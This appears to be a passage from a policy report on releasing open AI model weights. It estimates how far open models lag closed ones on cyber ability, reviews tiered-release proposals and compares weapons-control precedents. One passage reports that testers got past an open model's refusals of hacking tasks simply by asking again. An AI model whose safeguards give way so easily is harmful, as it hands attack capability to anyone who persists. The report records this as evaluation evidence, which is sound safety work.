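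People can support openness without publishing everything. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. At the start of Stinckwich and colleagues' report, two Asian Development Bank officials warn that demanding full openness for training data and weights could invite misuse. Computer security also has a strong culture of sharing, but delayed disclosure is routine there.

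Supporters of open models can also reconsider their views in public. In late October 2026, after a wave of serious software flaws that some people called "Black October", Nathan Lambert, a prominent supporter, revisited his earlier reassurance about GLM-5.3 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He wrote that the disclosures marked the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also took some comfort in reports that emergency security teams were overworked, which he thought "seems like the system working".

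Experience in computer security suggests that researchers may accept a delay with a known end more easily than permanent secrecy. The usual 90-day wait before disclosing a vulnerability is routine partly because everyone expects publication to follow. Staged release creates a similar expectation, but only for models that eventually become safe enough to publish.

### Restraint buys a few months

Withholding a model protects the public only until someone publishes an equivalent. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Even before that release, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that it was no longer possible to limit AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

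In 2026 several groups tried to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, usually by taking an open model and finding when a closed model first did as well. In May Epoch AI put the gap in general ability at four months on average since January. In July *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. Epoch's Barry measured the gap in hacking again in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Raschka compared general ability on 3 December.

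| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | The best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model | 93 days |
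| Raschka, December | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 177 days |

Part of the difference comes from the abilities they measured. Open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability, and further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI was less confident in its result for long attacks because it had fewer of them, and it couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it was bad at hacking or bad at long plans.

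The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open model had come out in the meantime. Epoch's October figure also includes time since release. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain it as the level of the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", counting back from October. GLM-5.3's weights had been public since about the end of August, so on that reading the gap was nearer five months at release, which is within AISI's range.

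Estimates of how far open models lag can vary by several months depending on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of about 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. A likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, which makes a model look better than it is.

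The comparison can also leave out the strongest closed models. Raschka counted only publicly available models, and noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A gap in months is a poor measure of the difference in ability when progress is fast. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the best closed American models in the same month that AISI put it four to seven months behind. Both assessments can be right, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large gains in April. AISI warned that its figures couldn't be used to predict how soon open models would match those gains.

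It isn't clear that the gap is closing. AISI's range for hacking was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and then fell. But Epoch's average for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to about four the following May. All these estimates put the best open model less than a year behind, and most put it less than seven months behind.

A delay of four to seven months is still useful. It covers at least one of the usual 90-day disclosure periods, and defenders regain the advantage with each new closed model, provided they get access first. Uren's conclusion is therefore too strong for software, even allowing for Glasswing's backlog. The same delay would help far less against biological weapons, where defences take years to develop.

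An open model that matches a closed one may also be cheaper to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with the open GLM-5.2, which got equally far. The safeguards AISI encountered were also weak. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past the refusals just by asking again.

### Proposals for tiered release

In a review published in July 2025 and reissued as a preprint in February 2026, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should release an advanced model's weights. They examined the European Union, the United States, China, Britain and international forums. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public, but their declaration didn't address the special problems of advanced models. Meta and DeepSeek have since written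 more detailed rules, but each company wrote its own.

Özcan and colleagues recommend tiered release, with wider access for models that have passed stricter tests. They think a developer should publish weights only when there is credible evidence that it can manage the risks. They defend putting the burden of proof on the developer by arguing that the lack of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety. They also want governments to prepare society for the models that are released.

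Toh and Jain's proposal, published in September 2026, is more specific about who should get what.

| Tier | Purpose | Access |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Teaching people how AI works, with models of deliberately limited ability | Open weights, with anonymous use allowed |
| AI for Exploration | Research, business and software development | Open or gated weights for weaker models; registration, identity checks and monitoring for stronger ones |
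| Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable systems, including those for defence and critical infrastructure | Vetted organisations only, with no public download |

One proposal would grade a model on its ability, its autonomy, the field where people will use it, and its purpose and safety record. The model's overall tier would be the highest it receives on any of these, so a developer couldn't avoid the rules by labelling a powerful model as educational. Training compute could set a minimum tier but couldn't prove that a model is safe, because developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing. Tests of dangerous abilities would count most in deciding between the top two tiers.

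The scheme would keep most models open, so people who value openness should find it easier to accept. An independent body would assign the tiers, which takes the decision away from the most optimistic developer. However, Toh and Jain describe the top tier as models "at or near the frontier". If officials read that as a comparison with the newest models, a model would become eligible for download as soon as better ones appeared, however dangerous it was. To prevent this, officials would need fixed limits on dangerous abilities.

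Enforcement is a harder problem. Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes to run the system in their own countries, and an international body to set the criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) does for technical standards. But companies follow IETF standards voluntarily, mostly because products that don't follow them won't work with everyone else's. An open model works just as well if its developer ignores the tiers, so governments would have to penalize developers who do.

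## How weapons norms formed and broke down, by comparison

Long before GPT-2, governments and scientists used treaties, informal agreements and export laws to try to hold back dangerous technologies, with very uneven results. Two cases that involved publishing information are the closest parallels to publishing weights, but the weapons cases are more informative about stigma and enforcement.

### Landmines

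By the mid-1990s, UN talks on landmines had produced only modest limits because every state had to agree, including those that used mines most. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-profit groups, wanted a complete ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states in Ottawa in October 1996 and ended the meeting by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a treaty. They would negotiate it outside the UN talks, so no single state could block it.

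Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for the norm against landmines in May 1997, when about 60 states supported a ban. That December, 122 states signed the treaty. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, calls this a quick cascade, which happened despite opposition from the United States, Russia and China. Finnemore thinks the campaign succeeded partly because nobody saw its leaders as pursuing a geopolitical agenda. Few advocates of restraint in AI have that advantage. Anthropic sells closed models, and the American officials who want to restrict Chinese models also want American ones to win.

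The treaty gives members four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land. It has no permanent inspection body, so members report on themselves and the campaign's researchers check on them in an annual report, *Landmine Monitor*. By 2026, 94 countries had finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. The norm also influenced the United States, which never joined. Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* traces how campaigners used the US government's own statements to press it for change, until the Obama administration adopted almost all of the ban in 2014.

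Then the five states nearest Russia left the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five blamed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They had joined from 2003 onwards (Delval and Rogers, 2026, *Legality and Reality*), when a Russian attack presumably seemed much less likely.

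Ukraine couldn't legally withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty during a war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty doesn't allow either. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, loosened American policy on mines in December 2025, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making them again. The remaining members rejected Ukraine's suspension and expressed "regret" at the withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking for four Latin American countries, complained that the response was too weak.

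ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the treaty still binds 162 countries, and that mines and leftover explosives killed or wounded 6,929 people in 2025. Most of the world still accepts the norm, but it has failed where armies most expect to need mines. The five countries gave up the norm because a neighbour that had never accepted it was using mines. American officials and companies reason similarly when they say the United States needs its own open models because China publishes so many.

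### Chemical weapons

Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* traces the ban on chemical weapons to a conference at The Hague in 1899, where delegates banned asphyxiating shells before anyone had developed one, largely because they didn't expect the ban to matter much. The 1899 ban applied only to wars between countries that had accepted it, and it lapsed if any other country joined the war. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar escape clause that depends on what rivals do.

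Germany used chlorine gas in the First World War and argued that it was no crueller than guns. After the war, the chemical industry and military supporters of gas warfare in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of new gases to win tariffs and funding. Their campaign backfired by frightening people into trying again to ban gas. At a naval conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, overrode the advice of a committee of experts and pushed through a treaty that banned gas. The treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

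AI developers take the same risk when they advertise what their models can do. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's hacking scores to show how good the model was, but this also gave its critics a reason to want it restricted.

Italy broke the norm against using gas during its war in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq broke it in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Price and Tannenwald point out that, unlike Germany, neither country defended gas as humane. Iraq didn't admit to using it until the last year of the war, and even then said it supported the general ban. They take this as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger, since even a country that violated it no longer challenged the ban itself. But the taboo gave much less protection to people whom the major powers didn't regard as equals. Italy excused its attacks by saying Ethiopia was not a civilised nation.

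Price and Tannenwald argue that fear of retaliation only partly explains why countries mostly didn't use gas in the Second World War. They note that the United States held back against Japanese troops in the tunnels and caves of the Pacific islands, where gas would have been very effective and Japan couldn't have retaliated with gas. Armies were also badly prepared for gas warfare, partly because the stigma had stopped them from treating gas as an ordinary weapon.

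The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further and banned possession. It also set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By 2023, OPCW inspectors had confirmed that governments had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

Syria was a harder test. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, Price argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013) that the outcry was reinforcing the norm, because both sides denied responsibility and Syria then joined the convention. This was too optimistic about Syria, at least in the short term, as investigators later attributed several more attacks to Bashar al-Assad's forces. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them only in July 2026, after Assad's fall (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). The next month, inspectors verified the destruction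 of 42 bombs that Assad's government had never declared (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Joining the convention had not made Assad's government disclose all its weapons, but it gave inspectors a legal basis to return.

The norm is under strain elsewhere too. The OPCW's Director-General expressed concern about a growing number of alleged attacks around the world in *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). Britain's ambassador, Rampling, accused Russia of continuing to develop and deploy highly toxic chemicals in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has stopped funding work to find and destroy chemical weapons.

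### Nuclear weapons

Two nuclear norms developed separately, one against using the weapons and one against spreading them.

There was no taboo on using nuclear weapons in 1945. Price and Tannenwald describe the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a continuation of the firebombing of Japanese cities, which most Americans supported. The stigma came later, as much larger thermonuclear weapons made nuclear war look out of proportion to any military aim. For roughly the first ten years, the United States had a near monopoly and little reason to fear retaliation, yet it didn't use the bomb in Korea or to help the French at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald argues that this restraint had a "normative basis". Deterrence, chance and doubts about the bomb's military value also contributed. The United States arguably never faced a case where its vital interests were at stake,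 so any estimate of the taboo's strength is partly a guess.

This taboo is a poor guide to publishing weights because it governs what a few governments do with weapons they already have. Publishing a model is more like giving the weapon to others, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 covers. Under the treaty, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to work towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and in return got access to peaceful nuclear technology, with international inspectors checking how they used it.

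In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than half a century later, nine had them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a bomb three years later. Inspectors also missed a secret Iraqi nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and governments later agreed to give them wider powers.

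Control of the fuel contributed more to this record than secrecy about bomb design. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to secret files to design a bomb, and within about three years they had a credible design. But a country also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large plants that inspectors and satellites can often find. AI's nearest equivalent is the advanced chips needed for training, though running a finished model takes far fewer. Finnemore similarly notes that governments don't monopolise software in general as they do nuclear weapons.

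### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. The convention banned developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, but had no inspectors.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. A scientist who defected in 1989 told British intelligence about the programme, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged it in 1992. Governments spent years negotiating inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing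 that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

The stigma led the Soviet government to lie about what it was doing rather than stop. Developers, by contrast, can't publish model weights in secret, but outsiders usually can't fully check the assessment behind a release, as METR found with gpt-oss. A norm of restraint would need something like inspectors to check those assessments.

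### Scientists who held back their results

Early in 1939, soon after the discovery of nuclear fission, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that it might lead to a bomb and asked colleagues not to publish work that could help Nazi Germany. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published evidence that fission released enough neutrons to make a chain reaction possible. The Americans then gave up on secrecy and published their own results. One group's refusal ended the agreement, much as the Brown University release undercut other groups' restraint over GPT-2.

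The second attempt, in 1940, went better. The physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to which American journals sent papers on fission before publishing them. Europe was by then at war, and most of the physicists involved wanted to keep their results from Germany. Unlike Szilard, the committee could also rely on editors to stop a paper. The discoverers of plutonium held back their main papers until 1946. Fermi withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor, while German physicists relied on a misleading measurement and chose heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

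Even when scientists kept their results secret, the lack of published papers could reveal that they were developing a weapon. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from American journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

Biologists tried temporary restraint in the 1970s. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results might cause disease. The following February, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these into rules for the research it funded, and later relaxed them as the experiments proved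 safer than feared.

As far as anyone knows, researchers respected the pause. It was short and covered only some experiments, most American scientists in the field depended on public funding, and few companies had a product to protect. Asilomar is an encouraging precedent for staged release, but it controlled experiments, and a laboratory can stop an experiment but can't take back a publication.

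The dispute over bird flu research in 2011 and 2012 was about publication. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The journals held the papers back, and in January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments.

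The board wanted the full methods to go only to people with a legitimate need for them, such as health officials watching for dangerous mutations, but nobody had a working system for doing this. In February, a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full. The board reversed itself in March after seeing revised versions, and the journals published the papers in May and June. The researchers had announced that they would pause experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

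This case had most of what advocates of restraint in AI want: a specific danger, two known authors, journals willing to wait and an official body to review the work. Even so, the papers came out after a delay of only several months. A major reason was the lack of a safe way to share the details, a problem AI developers can reduce by offering hosted access.

### Encryption

Until the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a crime. Companies could generally export only weakened versions, typically with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a computer that tried a million a second would try them all in less than 13 days.

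In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and people soon copied it onto computers abroad. Federal investigators looked into whether he had broken the export law, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, his supporters had printed PGP's source code as a book, which was legal to export, and volunteers abroad later scanned a printed edition back into a computer.

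The policy lost support for several reasons. American companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign rivals, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Online shopping needed strong encryption to be safe. In a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, courts held that source code was a form of speech, though the appeals court later withdrew its ruling so it could rehear the case. The government moved most encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and dropped most of the remaining limits in 2000.

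By then the weak versions were in software around the world. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could make many websites use 40-bit-era encryption, so a rule meant to help American intelligence was still endangering ordinary users fifteen years after the government dropped it.

Governments ran into a similar problem when they later put internet surveillance tools under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that grew out of the Cold War. Finnemore mentions a common criticism that this favoured security concerns over the needs of researchers and people who respond to cyberattacks. Tencent's filtering of Hy4 has the same drawback, since it removed skills that defenders use.

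### The cases side by side

The table compares the cases on six features. The entries are rough judgements, and several of them changed over time.

| Case | Capable actors | Violations visible? | Reversible? | Civilian value | Stigma | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Most armies, many armed groups | Usually | Slowly, by clearing mines | Almost none | Strong, now weaker near Russia | Monitoring by campaigners |
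| Chemical weapons | Most industrial states | Use often, stocks less so | Stocks only | High for many ingredients | Very strong | Inspectors and sanctions |
| Nuclear use | Nine states | At once | No | Almost none | Very strong | Fear of retaliation |
| Nuclear spread | Dozens of states, given time | Often, through fuel plants | Rarely | High for nuclear power | Strong | Inspectors, sanctions, sometimes force |
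| Biological weapons | Many states, perhaps some groups | Poorly | Stocks only | High for the research | Very strong | Very little |
| Fission papers | A few research groups | At once | No | Uncertain at the time | Weak until the war | Persuasion, then journals |
| Asilomar experiments | Perhaps a few hundred laboratories | Fairly well | Experiments can stop | High | Weak | Research funders |
| H5N1 papers | Two teams at first | At once | No | High for public health | Disputed | Journals and funders |
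| Encryption exports | Any good programmer | Often | No | Very high | Almost none | Criminal law |
| Weight release | A few leading developers, many behind them | At once | No | Very high | Weak and disputed | Little, mostly before release |

Releasing weights most resembles releasing encryption software. In both cases the product is useful to almost everyone, copies cost nothing, nobody can recall them, and many skilled people think sharing is right. Encryption exports faced stronger legal restrictions than weights ever have, and those restrictions still gave way within about a decade of PGP's release. If encryption were the only precedent, restraint in releasing weights would be unlikely to last.

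AI differs from encryption mainly in how many actors can produce it. A good programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, whereas training a leading model takes thousands of scarce chips. In this respect AI looks more like nuclear weapons, where controlling a physical input has worked better than controlling information. The resemblance weakens over time because open models now match closed ones within months. Others can use an open model once it is released, whereas one country's uranium enrichment doesn't add to another's supply. Chip controls could therefore reduce the number of developers who decide whether to publish weights, but they can't make the remaining developers withhold them.

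Judging by Asilomar and the wartime physics committee, a delay should have some success if somebody controls a step that researchers can't easily avoid. Journals controlled such a step in 1940, and funders did in 1976. Nobody has that control over the release of model weights, because a developer can post the files on its own website if a service such as Hugging Face refuses them. Governments could create it by requiring tests before release, roughly as Amodei proposed in July 2026.

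Everyone could see PGP spreading, and everyone sees a model's release, but seeing a violation helps only when somebody is able and willing to respond. Stigma doesn't guarantee compliance either, as the Soviet programme shows, though it seems to be what kept most armies from using gas when they could have done so unpunished.

The landmine ban spread quickly without the great powers, and it could protect the countries that joined even while others stayed out. Restraint on releasing model weights can't protect those who practice it while others keep releasing, which limits the ban as a model. Recent withdrawals from the ban also suggest that even a mature norm weakens when its members feel threatened by someone outside it.

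A stigma against publishing weights would also be harder to create than these older ones. Gas and mines have visible victims, and the army that used them is to blame. When someone attacks a hospital with the help of an open model, most people will blame the attacker before the model's publisher, and often nobody will know which model was used. A disaster clearly traceable to a published model might change that.

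Ten cases can't prove any of this. They are famous partly because something dramatic happened, and norms against weapons that nobody built have left less of a record. Many of the features also occur together, so it is hard to say which one caused the outcome.

### Are weights weapons at all?

People who favour openness object to comparing models with weapons. A mine is made to injure people, but a model that can plan an attack can also translate a letter, teach chemistry or fix the flaw an attacker would have used. Zuckerberg compared open models to Linux, which nobody treats as a weapon even though criminals and armies use it. On this view, talk of "proliferation" assumes without proof that models are like weapons, and encourages governments to control a general technology because of a few bad uses.

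A technology's civilian value doesn't rule out a norm against some uses of it. Chlorine purifies drinking water and has killed soldiers. The Chemical Weapons Convention accounts for both uses by defining a weapon mainly according to its purpose, so a factory can make dangerous chemicals for peaceful use and let inspectors in. Price and Tannenwald add that a technology's characteristics don't automatically determine whether its use becomes taboo. The nuclear taboo came to cover very small bombs, and plans for "peaceful nuclear explosions" failed despite their practical uses.

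But this reply supports norms on use more than norms on publication. A chemical company can ask who is buying and refuse to sell, whereas a developer that publishes weights can't choose who uses them, so it has to allow all uses or none. Advocates of restraint therefore need to show that the harm from bad uses outweighs the benefits of all the others, and for nearly every model published so far they haven't.

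The case for withholding weights is stronger for a narrow class of models. Hendrycks and colleagues compared weights that could help make a biological weapon to a recipe for one. Withholding such weights is reasonable whatever else the model can do, especially if the developer can remove the dangerous capability and release the rest. Developers have tried to do this through capability filtering, with modest results so far.

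The objection applies least to encryption, which was general-purpose software even though the government classified it as a munition. But encryption mostly protects its users, while a model such as GLM-5.3 can be used for attack as well as defence. The free-speech argument is also weaker for weights, because programmers read source code to learn from one another, and nobody reads billions of numbers that way. The US government still restricts encryption exports to a few heavily sanctioned countries and reviews some specialised products, but almost everyone else uses strong encryption every day.
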